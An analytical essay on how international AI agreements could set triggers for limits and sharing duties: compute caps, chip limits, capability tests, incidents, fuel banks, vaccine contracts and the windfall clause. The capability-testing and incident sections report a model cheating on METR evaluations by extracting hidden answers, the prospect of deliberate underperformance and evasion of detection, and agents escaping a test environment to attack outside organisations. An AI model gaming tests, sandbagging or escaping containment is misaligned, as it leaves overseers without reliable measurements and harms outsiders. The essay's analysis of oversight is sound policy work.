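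MIRI would set the threshold low. It compares AI development to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where it is sensible to brake. That is a good argument for caution if one accepts MIRI's view of the danger, but it isn't a reason to choose $10^{24}$ FLOP over $10^{23}$ or $10^{25}$. Practical considerations helped to narrow the range, since hobbyists won't reach $10^{22}$ FLOP by accident, and someone with the largest group of chips that the draft leaves unmonitored would need about two years to reach $10^{24}$.

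The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set very different limits. The table also includes the MIRI draft. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil set out their two levels in separate papers. Tolga Bilge wrote a draft treaty, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a certification scheme for countries, and PauseAI is a campaign group.

| Proposal | Regulation begins (FLOP) | Only an international laboratory may train above | Nobody may train above |
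|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | $10^{21}$ | $10^{24}$ | |
| MIRI draft | $10^{22}$ | | $10^{24}$ |
| Bilge | $10^{23}$ | $10^{23}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Trager and colleagues | $10^{24}$ | | |
| PauseAI | $10^{25}$ | | |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | | "tolerable" risk | "unacceptable" risk |

At $10^{24}$ FLOP, Trager's scheme would start to regulate development, Miotti and Wasil would hand it over to a multinational body, and the MIRI draft would prohibit it. Across these texts and actual legislation, lower thresholds tend to come with more severe duties. President Biden's 2023 executive order only asked developers to report, and it applied above $10^{26}$ FLOP, a hundred times the level at which MIRI would prohibit training. The thresholds seem to reflect how worried their drafters are more than any shared estimate of where the danger begins.

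### How a fixed cap drifts

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Suppose that efficiency improves $g$-fold each year. A cap of $C$ FLOP then allows, after $t$ years, a model that would have needed

$$C \times g^{t}$$

If algorithms become $g$ times more efficient each year, a training run of $C$ FLOP $t$ years into an agreement can achieve what took $C g^t$ FLOP when the agreement began. With $g = 3$, a run at a cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP can achieve after three years what took $2.7 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP at the start. With $g = 6$, it can achieve what took about $2.2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, so developers who obeyed the cap could match the largest runs from the year states adopted it.

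| Yearly gain $g$ | What $10^{24}$ FLOP is worth after three years, in FLOP of the first year | Years until it is worth $10^{26}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $8 \times 10^{24}$ | 6.6 |
| 3 | $2.7 \times 10^{25}$ | 4.2 |
| 6 | $2.2 \times 10^{26}$ | 2.6 |
| 10 | $10^{27}$ | 2.0 |
| 60 | $2.2 \times 10^{29}$ | 1.1 |

To keep the cap equally strict, the parties would have to divide it by $g$ every year. At $g = 6$, it would fall to about $4.6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP in three years, below the level at which monitoring starts under the MIRI draft. Proposals generally provide for revision, some of them at annual meetings of states, but at $g = 6$ a cap would be six times looser by the first meeting.

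The estimates of $g$ cover almost the whole table. Scher and colleagues use 3, from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6, also from a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines scores from many tests into one capability scale and estimates how fast the compute needed to reach each level falls. Its central estimate is about 6, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50. For only the models with the best algorithms, its estimate is about 9, with a range from 3 to 40. IFP says the rate may be at least 10, and *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports estimates from 3 to 60.

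Some of this disagreement is about what to count. IFP's figure includes gains from better data, post-training, longer running time and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps). This broad figure is probably more relevant to a treaty, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous if the improvement came from its scaffolding. But a cap on training compute doesn't limit scaffolding, which a developer can add to a model years after training.

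The gains also come unevenly. Ho and colleagues estimated that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, produced a 7.2-fold saving, equal to nearly two years of average progress. A schedule that cut the cap threefold every January would roughly match average progress but fall behind after another invention of that size.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that a single $g$ may not fit models of all sizes. It tested older and newer training methods at several scales and found that the efficiency gain from newer methods grows with the amount of compute. The usual estimate for large models is a 22,000-fold gain over a decade, or about 2.7-fold a year. For tiny models trained with $10^{16}$ FLOP, the gain over the same decade could be only 20-fold, or about 1.35-fold a year.

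### Would an agreement slow the drift?

These findings suggest that a cap might reduce $g$ by itself. If some innovations help only in very large runs, a treaty that forbids those runs removes their benefit. Researchers would also find it harder to discover such innovations without large experiments. However, a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP is a hundred million times larger than one of $10^{16}$, so slow progress at the smaller scale is only weak evidence of slow progress just under the cap.

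A cap also gives companies a strong incentive to improve efficiency, because they can't get a better model by buying more chips. They will put their money and their best researchers into this work. Existing AI systems may help them, since the MIRI draft lets people keep using those models.

Scher and colleagues propose restricting research directly rather than relying on the cap to slow it. Their draft bans work that advances AI towards superintelligence, and the list of approved techniques is meant to keep any forbidden discovery out of the monitored runs. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, which would make a ban easier to police. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, thinks governments would need some restriction on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

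A partly successful ban would still help a great deal. If it reduced $g$ from 3 to 1.5, the cap would take about eleven years instead of four to become equivalent to $10^{26}$ FLOP.

Without limits on research, a compute cap removes only part of the growth it targets. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If efficiency also triples each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and a cap reduces this to threefold. On a logarithmic scale, the cap removes about 59 per cent of the growth. If efficiency instead grows tenfold a year, the cap removes 41 per cent. Many governments would find it hard to defend a ban on the largest training runs that left more than half of the growth in place. This is probably why the most serious proposals for a halt regulate research, although their authors say they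 dislike doing so.

### Chips held

A treaty can limit the hardware that could perform a run instead of the number of operations in the run. The MIRI draft requires parties to declare any group of connected chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s and keep it in a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost around $500,000 in 2025. The limit is based on capacity rather than the number of chips, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two H100s, and better hardware doesn't loosen the limit.

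Better algorithms weaken a limit on the number of chips. Sixteen H100s running at a realistic rate take about a week to reach $10^{22}$ FLOP and two years to reach $10^{24}$. If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of $g = 3$ each year, then after three years the same chips would need only 27 days to train a model that took two years at the start. At $g = 6$, they would need less than four days. To keep the limit equally strict at $g = 3$, the parties would have to lower it from 16 chips to less than one over those three years, and inspectors would soon have to check home computers.

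A chip limit addresses the risk from training AI models better than the risk from using them. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Someone who obtained a dangerous model could therefore use it while staying far below the limit.

The obvious way to evade the limit is to spread chips over many sites, each with fewer than 16, and train one model across all of them. The draft counts chips as one group if they sit in the same place, work together or share a connection faster than 25 gigabits a second, and it also caps the group's total memory. These rules make training across sites slow and awkward today, but researchers are improving the methods.

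A party could also hide a whole cluster. The number of undeclared chips then matters, even if they are a small share of the world's total. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in about 12 days. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services can probably find clusters of 10,000 chips, but are unsure about clusters of 1,000.

### What the compute is used for

In principle, a treaty could cap the share of a company's compute that goes into making models more capable. Two companies with the same chips can pose quite different risks if one mostly serves customers and the other mostly builds its next model. IFP says the leading companies now use more compute to develop new models than to serve the public. It would like companies to publish how they divide their compute among kinds of training, other research and commercial use.

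The share of a company's chips used for capabilities research stays useful as an indicator for a long time, since it doesn't depend on how fast chips or algorithms are. But it doesn't reflect how many chips the company has. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and uses 60 per cent of them for capabilities research. It then expands to 300,000 chips and uses 30 per cent. This halves the share, which suggests more caution, but the number of chips used for capabilities research has risen from 60,000 to 90,000.

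It would also be very easy to game, because the company decides what to call each job. Work that makes a model follow instructions better is safety research, but it also makes the product more useful. When AI agents run experiments, or one model writes training data for another, the chips are doing inference, the same kind of work as answering customers. IFP says a rule that allows reinforcement learning (training by reward) only if it makes models better aligned may be impossible to verify even in principle.

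The share of compute used for capabilities research is more promising as something for a treaty to change than as its trigger. Once some other event had triggered the treaty, it could require companies to move a given amount of compute from capabilities research to safety or to ordinary customers. The labelling problem would remain, but the labels wouldn't be used to decide whether there was an emergency.

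### Tested capabilities

A trigger based on what a model can do is closer to the risk than any count of chips or operations, and MIRI says it would prefer such a trigger. But it objects that nobody can know a model's capabilities with confidence before training it, and after training it may be too late. Someone can copy a trained model in minutes, and Barnett argues that a state could probably never prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. The MIRI draft lets its technical body ask for intermediate versions of a model in the monitored band. Testing a model during training reduces the problem but can't remove it, because a half-trained model may already be worth stealing.

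A limit on AI development can be tied to compute, which is easy to define but only loosely related to danger. Capability is closely related to danger, but a 2026 test of one leading model showed that it is hard to determine.

In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it used intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

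METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR called none of these figures robust.

Suppose a treaty required a pause at a time horizon of 24 hours. Sol's developer could continue under one scoring rule but would have to pause under the other two. The lowest estimate has a confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours, which includes the threshold, so the treaty would have to say whether the central estimate or the upper end counts. Under the usual rule, cheating counts as failure, so a model that cheats more gets a lower score and is less likely to trigger the pause.

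METR still judged that Sol's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models, based on other test results from OpenAI and the general trend. An evaluator applying an open trigger can use such evidence when a test breaks down, but a clause that refers to a single score does not allow this.

A score can also depend on the harness, the software that presents a test to a model and manages its memory of earlier steps. Suppose a model solves 60 per cent of a set of puzzles with a neutral harness and 95 per cent with one its developer designed. A trigger set at 80 per cent would be met only if the testers used the developer's harness.

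Although the neutral harness is fairer for comparing companies, a restraint trigger should arguably use the higher score, since a criminal or a rogue agent could use the better software too. Drafters could require testers to try several harnesses, up to a fixed budget, and take the best result.

A capability trigger therefore has to set the test procedure as well as the score. The text or an annex would need to specify the version of the test, the harness, the number of attempts, the time and money allowed for each, how cheating is treated, and the margin of error. It would also need to specify which version of the model the testers get. OpenAI, for example, gave METR both the final model and a "railfree" version. Each of these choices can raise or lower the score, and the developer will usually know best which it will do.

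Developers normally want high scores, but a restraint trigger would make them want low ones, which a company can get by putting little effort into the test. METR saw Sol reason about the evaluation environment, and a model that recognises a test could also do worse on purpose. Testers have far less practice at detecting deliberately low scores than inflated ones.

Tests go out of date as well. A benchmark stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* notes that this can happen quickly even to tasks METR designed to avoid it. A threshold is useless if it lies above the range in which the test is reliable, so the parties may have to agree on a new test just as models approach the old threshold.

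Even a clean result may be hard to interpret. Scholefield and colleagues cite Luca Righetti's argument that a model that can't answer hard biology questions is probably safe in that respect, but one that can won't necessarily help a novice make a weapon. He suggests starting from evidence that would convince a sceptical policymaker, such as a controlled trial in which non-experts try the relevant laboratory work with and without AI. That would be much stronger evidence than a quiz, but such a trial takes months, and developers may have released a better model before it ends. Miotti and Wasil would avoid part of the difficulty by making the developer show that a model is safe. An inconclusive test would then stop the model, whereas it would let the model through if someone had to show that it was dangerous. With tests this unreliable, the burden of proof may matter more than the threshold.

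### Automation of AI research

Some proposals focus only on AI systems' ability to do AI research. The fear is that AI systems will improve their successors faster than people can check them. Davidson (2025), in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, proposed that companies watch for early signs of this and pause if they see them, unless specified protections are already in place.

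A test can show whether a model is able to do research tasks, but not how much of a company's research AI systems do. For that, an agreement would need figures from inside the company. IFP suggests several, including the number of human researchers compared with the amount of AI use, how often a person reviews or corrects the work, and how much compute goes to experiments designed by AI compared with those designed by people.

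Observers disagree about how well such figures track the risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that held a workshop on the subject in July 2025, reports that some expect full automation and a rapid acceleration, while others see research with AI as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. IFP points out that full automation might only maintain the present rate of progress, because a shortage of chips or good data could hold progress back. In August 2026, IFP found the evidence on acceleration mixed. Anthropic's own measurements suggested faster progress, while those of the research group Epoch AI showed no recent change.

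A company could easily game the measure, for example by having an employee click "approve" on every experiment and reporting that a person had reviewed them all. The measure would also become less useful as automation advanced. Once AI systems do 99 per cent of the tasks, the percentage can hardly rise further, although the speed of research might still increase tenfold.

The pace of improvement may be a better indicator, since it measures what people fear. IFP mentions a possible threshold for how much a company's successive models improve on hard tests within a given time. Such a threshold would have all the problems of capability tests, and they would affect both of the scores being compared.

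### Incidents

An incident trigger ties a limit to something that has already gone wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal test environment and attacked outside organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face. A treaty could require a developer to halt after an event like that, or a series of events that together caused a given amount of damage.

Damage measured in money or lives means the same thing in 2030 as in 2026, so this indicator hardly goes out of date, and governments that disagree about every forecast may still agree that an attack took place. Its drawback is that it detects a danger only after harm has occurred. It therefore suits dangers that cause small accidents before serious ones, but is no use against a danger whose first serious accident is irreversible.

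A trigger tied to incidents also depends on somebody noticing and reporting them. According to IFP, neither California's nor New York's law on frontier AI would have required OpenAI to disclose the July attack. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. If reports can lead to a halt, however, a company with good monitoring will report more incidents than a careless one and suffer more for it. Drafters could reduce this problem by counting only harm to outsiders, which a company can't so easily overlook, or by treating an unreported incident much more severely than a reported one.

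A fall in incidents isn't necessarily good news either. METR found it reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt and that OpenAI caught and shared it. METR says it could become more worried if later models show much less misbehaviour, because they may have learned to avoid detection.

### The Institute for Progress proposal

More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to help develop the means to "pace" automated AI research. IFP's August 2026 report proposes an if-then rule for this pacing. The government would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, researchers and compute would move from that work to safety research, better defences or the wider use of existing models.

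IFP doesn't set the thresholds itself. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's body for testing AI, to develop them with companies and outside experts, and it wants the United States and China to work on common guidelines in their new dialogue. It gives a few examples, which it says are illustrations and not proposals:

- successive models improve by more than a set amount in a set time;
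- an AI system finds an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption, such as RSA or AES;
- someone uses an AI system to design and make an effective biological weapon with equipment below a certain cost;
- misaligned AI systems cause more than a set amount of harm over a period, in one incident or several.

The encryption example is the most precise, because cryptographers in any country could check the method themselves. It also comes very late, because once an AI system has found an efficient way to break RSA, banks and governments are already exposed. The same is true if the biological weapon exists. Drafters who wanted a warning would have to choose an earlier stage, such as success against a weakened version of the same encryption, and accept more false alarms.

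Crossing a threshold, however exact, would only oblige the government to consider moving resources. IFP says this is deliberate, because it doesn't think automation justifies intervention yet and mainly wants officials and companies to have plans in case it does later.

The report also points out that better defences raise the level of capability at which a slowdown becomes necessary. Most proposals for a fixed limit leave this out. A model that can find thousands of software flaws is much less dangerous once defenders have used a similar model to repair them. The right threshold can therefore move up as well as down, which a compute cap that only falls would not take into account.

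### Compute as a first filter

Because the indicators fail in different ways, many researchers favor combining them, as Scholefield and colleagues do in their two-stage treaty. Training compute serves as what Heim and Koessler call an "initial filter", and evaluators then examine the models above the threshold. Compute suits this role because it is easy to measure and can be estimated before training. A compute threshold also exempts the thousands of small models that give no cause for concern.

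A threshold that selects models for testing can be set much lower than one that bans them, because a developer whose harmless model is selected loses some time and the cost of a test rather than the model itself. The MIRI draft takes roughly this approach between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP, where a run may go ahead under supervision and the agreement's technical body can pause it if the monitors see worrying capabilities.

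Using two tests in sequence, so that a model is stopped only if both flag it, also misses more dangerous models than either test would alone. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute filter catches 90 of 100 dangerous models and the evaluators recognise 80% of the dangerous models they examine. Together they stop 72 and miss 28. If either test were enough to stop a model, only 2 would get through, provided the tests fail independently. But the evaluators would then have to examine every small model as well, and the compute filter would stop every large model, dangerous or not.

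Lowering the FLOP threshold helps only up to a point. If the filter caught 98 of the 100, the system would stop about 78, and the evaluators would miss most of the rest. With tests as weak as today's, spending on better evaluation would then prevent more failures than lowering the threshold further.

Like a cap, the filter becomes less strict over time, so increasingly capable models fall below it each year and go untested. An incident clause could cover some of these models. If one caused serious harm, the agreement could require evaluators to test every model of the same kind, whatever its training compute.

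## When a party must share compute, data or model access

A duty to share is easier to tie to a measurable condition than a limit on development is. The duty can apply when a country's chip deliveries stop or a company's profits pass a given sum, and checking either doesn't require estimating how dangerous a model is. But the party that has to share may have strong reasons to argue that the condition hasn't been met.

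An agreement could require sharing on four occasions, and each needs its own trigger:

| Occasion | What the trigger has to settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A member's supply is cut | Size of the shortfall, which causes count, what the member must try first | An exporter refuses chip licences |
| An emergency affects every member | What counts as an emergency, how much each supplier gives | A cyberattack hits banks in many countries |
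| A developer's gains pass a level | Which gains count, and over what period | One company earns 1 per cent of world output |
| A member accepts safety conditions | The conditions, who certifies them, how a member loses its certificate | A state opens its data centres to inspectors and may then import chips |

### The nuclear fuel bank

The closest precedent for helping a member whose supply has been cut is the low-enriched uranium (LEU) bank of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. Most power reactors run on LEU, but a plant that makes it could also enrich uranium for bombs. The bank gives countries less reason to build such plants, because they could get fuel if their suppliers cut them off. It holds 90 tonnes of LEU in eastern Kazakhstan, enough to power a large city for three years, according to the IAEA.

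The IAEA sets out how a country would get this fuel:

1. Exceptional circumstances affecting the availability or transfer of LEU disrupt the supply to a nuclear power plant.
2. The country fails to get LEU on the market, from another government or by any other means, and asks the IAEA for help.
3. The IAEA's Director General checks the country's record. It must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which puts all its peaceful nuclear material under inspection. The IAEA's latest annual report must have found no diversion of declared material, and the agency's Board of Governors must have no safeguards issue about the country under consideration.
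4. The Director General decides whether the request meets the criteria and keeps the Board informed.
5. The country signs a supply agreement and pays the full cost of restocking the bank. The uranium then leaves by train.

The safeguards conditions are quick to check, because the IAEA has already written its annual report and the Board knows what is on its agenda. The disruption condition is an open trigger, because it sets no minimum length for the disruption and leaves unclear whether "exceptional circumstances" include a supplier's bankruptcy.

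An earlier draft excluded disruptions with technical or commercial causes. In *Assurance of Nuclear Fuel Supply*, Goldschmidt (2009), a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, doubted that the Director General could identify those causes. He pointed out that the agency doesn't know what commercial fuel contracts contain, and that those contracts usually leave disputes to three arbitrators, who can take months or years to decide. He also asked how the Director General would confirm that a country had been unable to buy replacement fuel. The current criteria no longer mention commercial causes, but the Director General would still have to decide whether the circumstances were exceptional and whether the country had really tried to buy fuel on the market.

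The same dispute could arise over chips, because an exporter that stops deliveries will probably say that the buyer broke its licence terms. An AI agreement could handle this better than the fuel bank, because a lender can withdraw computing time but can't recover fuel that a reactor has burned. A loan of computing time could start when deliveries stopped, and arbitrators could decide later who was to blame. If they blamed the borrower, the loan would end and the borrower would pay a penalty rate for the hours it had used.

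The present criteria close another gap that Goldschmidt noticed. The draft didn't require a comprehensive safeguards agreement, so nuclear-weapon states and countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty could have used the bank. But the criteria still refer only to declared material, and Goldschmidt also wanted the IAEA to confirm that it had no sign of undeclared material. An AI agreement would repeat this mistake if it helped a member that passed inspections of its declared data centres but trained models on a hidden cluster.

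The price protects the bank against false alarms, because few countries would invent a shortage if emergency fuel cost them as much as ordinary fuel. Russia's separate reserve of 120 tonnes at Angarsk also charges the market spot price, according to the IAEA's *Agreement Signed to Set Up a Low Enriched Uranium Reserve*. However, a shortage pushes prices up, so a poor country might qualify for fuel it can't afford. The invented computing-time clause doesn't include a price. If the loans were free, a member might delay replacing its old chips and borrow computing time from its partners instead.

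Rauf (2015) describes a dispute over "flags", the conditions that countries attach to nuclear material they export. Some supplier states wanted the IAEA to get their consent before passing on their uranium. The agency's staff objected that a guarantee isn't credible if it depends on a supplier's consent. Chips have a similar problem, because the US government could use its export licences to reserve a right to veto loans of computing time.

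Nobody seems to have used the IAEA's low-enriched uranium bank. The host factory said in August 2024 that it had received no requests since the bank opened in December 2019, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* (2024). A more recent article, Al Bayan's *بنك الوقود النووي في كازخستان*, still gives the stock as 90 tonnes.

This could mean that the market worked, or that the bank's existence reassured countries. It could also mean that a country in trouble decided not to apply after seeing the conditions, which Rauf calls stricter than any national export controls. The record doesn't show which explanation is right. In any case, no Director General has had to decide in a real case what "exceptional" means.

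The bank is also small. Rauf puts its stock at three reactor reloads, while the market provides more than 380 a year. Its small size keeps it from distorting the market, but also means it could help only a few countries at once.

The IAEA fuel bank was slow to set up, even with little opposition. *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan*, in Arms Control Today, reports that the Board approved it in December 2010 by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions. The bank opened nine years later. The host agreement with Kazakhstan alone took almost three and a half years to negotiate. If an AI agreement took as long to set up, the chips lent under it would be several generations out of date.

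### A reserve of computing power

Uranium can be stored for many years, but unused computing time is lost, and chips lose value even when idle. Donors gave the fuel bank 150 million dollars, which Al Bayan says is enough for twenty years, or 7.5 million a year. At the 2025 price of about 31,000 dollars for an H100, a reserve of 10,000 chips would cost around 310 million dollars. Replacing them every five years would cost an average of 62 million dollars a year, not counting electricity and buildings.

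The members could make a reserve cheaper by renting its chips to customers who agree to give them up at short notice. Much AI work, such as generating training data, can stop and resume later. The reserve would then cost the members only the discount that these customers expect, and the trigger would determine whose jobs the chips run.

The reserve could also consist of promises. One proposal in an IAEA document put back-up commitments ahead of any physical stock of uranium. After a political disruption, companies that enrich uranium would supply a country that met criteria fixed in advance, and the companies' governments would commit to allowing this. Cloud companies could make similar promises, but they would need the same commitment from their governments.

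A political disruption to chip supply would most likely be an export ban, which would not trigger the hypothetical clause. If an exporter refuses new licences, a country's existing chips keep running. Its metered capacity stays level and never falls below 70 per cent of the previous year's average, even though the country falls further behind its competitors every month.

Drafters worried about export bans could compare deliveries with orders instead. A member might become entitled to a loan if it had received less than half of the chips due to arrive in the previous six months. Members could inflate the number due by ordering more than they needed, so the clause should count only orders on which the buyer had paid a substantial deposit.

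If every party to a sharing agreement depends on the same supplier, better drafting can't remove that risk. Schwab and colleagues note that much domestic AI policy in middle powers aims to secure a fair share of AI's benefits, including access to compute, and that many of these governments find this more pressing than controlling the risks. They might reasonably want to pool their chips, but if all their chips need American export licences, a single US decision could cut off every member and leave none with any to spare for the others. A pool would be much more useful if some members had a different supplier.

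### Vaccine contracts signed in advance

In a shared emergency, the suppliers of a resource need it too. The Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted in 2011, is meant to settle in advance who gets what. Indonesia had stopped sending WHO samples of H5N1 bird flu because companies used such samples to develop vaccines that poorer countries then struggled to buy. Under the Framework, countries share samples through a network of laboratories, and a company that receives them signs a contract promising something in return.

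A company that receives virus samples must sign a contract with WHO, and its duty to supply vaccines or drugs begins when there is a pandemic. WHO's contract template asks makers of vaccines and antiviral drugs to choose at least two of six commitments. A company can donate at least 10 per cent of its pandemic vaccine as it is produced, or reserve at least 10 per cent for WHO at affordable prices. It can make similar promises about antiviral drugs, or license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries, with or without royalties. The pathogen annex to the 2025 pandemic agreement would also set a minimum donation of 10 per cent, according to Munoz Tellez (2025).

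A footnote in the template lets WHO negotiate the percentages between 5 and 20 per cent. In the first nine contracts with vaccine makers, only Novartis promised to donate the full 10 per cent, and no company chose to license its technology. By 2025, 15 manufacturers had signed. Some had promised up to 15 per cent of their output in donations and cheap sales combined, according to *Balancing Innovation and Equity* (2025), an article by one current and one former employee of vaccine makers.

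The main strength of this arrangement is that a company wants the samples now, while the pandemic in which it would have to give up vaccine may be decades away. But a company can avoid signing if it can get what it needs another way, such as by working from a virus's genetic sequence instead of a physical sample. A 2019 amendment partly addressed this by requiring a contract for some indirect uses of the material, according to WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework for the sharing of influenza viruses* (2022).

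Governments could use the same timing with AI companies by requiring a contract before granting something a developer wants now, such as a chip licence, a grid connection or access to public data. Countries with good medical records might release them only to developers that promise access to their models in an emergency. However, developers can often train on other data, whereas a sample of a new virus can be irreplaceable, so data holders would need to act together to have much influence.

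The Framework also shows that an international body can contract directly with companies, which matters for AI because private companies own most of the chips and models. But no influenza pandemic has occurred since 2011, so no company has had to deliver. *Balancing Innovation and Equity* says that the system's feasibility has "never been tested" and questions whether companies could export their promised share. During COVID-19, 104 countries restricted exports of vaccines or the materials for making them. The contracts excuse a company if its government seizes or embargoes its output, so delivery depends on the government not intervening. A contract for computing time would have the same weakness unless the government had also signed.

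In March 2020, the US government, IBM and other companies, universities and laboratories formed the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, which gave researchers free time on supercomputers. It had no advance contract, and so no trigger, because its members volunteered after the emergency began. They were able to do so because they wanted the research to succeed and probably had other work that could wait. Volunteers would be much harder to find in a cyberattack that every government was trying to repel with the same AI systems.

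An emergency clause could set different thresholds for different resources. Data about an attack takes almost no resources to copy, so members could share it at the first credible warning. Access to a model through an interface might require a declared emergency, because it uses the provider's chips. Handing over weights should require far stronger evidence, or the agreement could rule it out, because the transfer could not be undone if the alarm proved false. If a member needed to run a model under its own control, a trusted operator could host the weights and let the member use the model without being able to copy the weights.

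### The windfall clause

The most fully specified sharing trigger for AI concerns money. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose that AI companies promise in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits for the benefit of humanity. The amount depends on a company's profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profits within its bracket:

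| Profits as a share of gross world product | Share of profits in this bracket that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that earns 5 trillion dollars in 2060, when the world produces 268 trillion. The brackets start at 0.268 trillion and 2.68 trillion, so the company owes, in trillions of dollars,

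$$0.01 \times (2.68 - 0.268) + 0.20 \times (5 - 2.68) \approx 0.488$$

or about 488 billion dollars for that year.

The threshold rises with the world economy, so inflation and ordinary growth don't weaken it the way better algorithms weaken a compute cap. The company keeps at least half of every extra dollar, so it always has a reason to earn more. The 1 per cent bracket is meant to show that signatories intend to pay, and to test the system while the sums are small.

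The brackets are precise, but the drafters would still have to define both profit and world output. World output is now about 120 trillion dollars a year at market exchange rates, which puts the first threshold at about 120 billion. Adjusted for price differences between countries, world output is more than 200 trillion, which raises the threshold to more than 200 billion. The most profitable technology companies already earn about 120 billion a year, largely from products that don't depend on any breakthrough in AI. The contract would have to specify whether those profits count, and a company that sells advertising improved by AI could argue for years about how much of its profit came from the AI.

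O'Keefe and colleagues worry about accounting tricks and contractual loopholes. A company could also stay below the threshold legitimately by spending its income on new data centres. It would then report little profit, even if it controlled much of the world's computing power.

"The Windfall Clause" presents its proposed clause as cheap to sign early. For a company with a 1 per cent chance of earning 5 trillion dollars a year from 2060 onwards, the paper estimates an expected cost of about 650 million dollars in present value, about 60 per cent more than the largest American corporate donor gave in 2015. (Discounting from 2060 to 2019 at exactly 10 per cent, the rate the paper mentions, gives closer to 980 million, so the estimate may use a slightly higher rate.) If the company instead had a 20 per cent chance of such profits, starting in ten years, the expected cost would be about 376 billion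 dollars, assuming the same yearly payment and a 10 per cent discount rate. Companies are likely to accept this trigger only while they think they will probably never meet it.

No leading AI company appears to have adopted the clause. OpenAI introduced a related arrangement in 2019, capping first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment and assigning anything above the cap to its non-profit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in October 2025. The non-profit instead received a large shareholding and a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. This is still a gains trigger, but it pays OpenAI's own non-profit and doesn't oblige the non-profit to share the money with other countries.

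Governments could also tax the profits. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a tax might be better, and suggest reducing what a company owes if taxes and the clause together took too much. But they argue that the clause needs the consent of companies instead of political majorities, and could send money abroad more easily than most taxes.

### Chips in exchange for safety rules

The other proposals mostly tie sharing to good conduct. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that an international agency certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and that only certified countries be allowed to import advanced chips. A certified country's rules might require companies to report large training runs in advance, protect their models from theft, open data centres to auditors and share safety tests. The import condition is simple to apply because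 it depends only on whether a country is certified. The difficult judgements are in the certification standards, which Belfield expects governments to develop through AI summits.

Belfield also proposes a partnership in which the United States, its allies and companies would carry out frontier training runs together, beginning with a pilot project. Members would again get access to chips in return for taking part. Under a similar 2024 proposal, Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", members would regulate frontier AI, share the benefits of safe systems and use their control of chips to stop outsiders from undercutting them. The proposal does not specify when members could demand benefits or how much they could demand.

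A 2025 report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, describes a wider range of options for sharing benefits: resources such as compute and data, access to AI systems, and money. Many of these could run as ongoing programmes, like development aid, and would need a budget more than a condition that triggers sharing.

Governments already make deals of this kind. In May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a plan for a very large AI data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirates promised to align their national security rules more closely with American ones and to invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department approved chip exports to an Emirati and a Saudi company on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. Meeting such conditions does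 not give buyers a right to a fixed quantity of chips, and Washington can change the conditions for its next licence.

The drafters also need to decide what happens when a member breaks the conditions. A supplier that ships chips can refuse further shipments, but the chips already in the country may keep working for years. If members instead use chips in another country through the cloud, the supplier can cut off a violator within minutes. This makes the safety conditions easier to enforce, but even a member that complies would have to trust the supplier not to cut it off for some other reason.

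### When the supplier needs the resource itself

A member that owes computing time to a partner has the strongest reason to dispute a trigger when that time is most valuable. Suppose it owes the use of 8,000 chips for 60 days, and a chip rents for 3 dollars an hour. By refusing, it keeps computing time worth about 35 million dollars. If a crisis raises the price to 15 dollars an hour, it keeps about 173 million dollars' worth. A fixed penalty of 50 million dollars would exceed the gain from refusing in the first case but fall far short of it in the second, so the penalty should follow the market price. Even then, a government that thinks its own security is at stake may pay the penalty rather than share.

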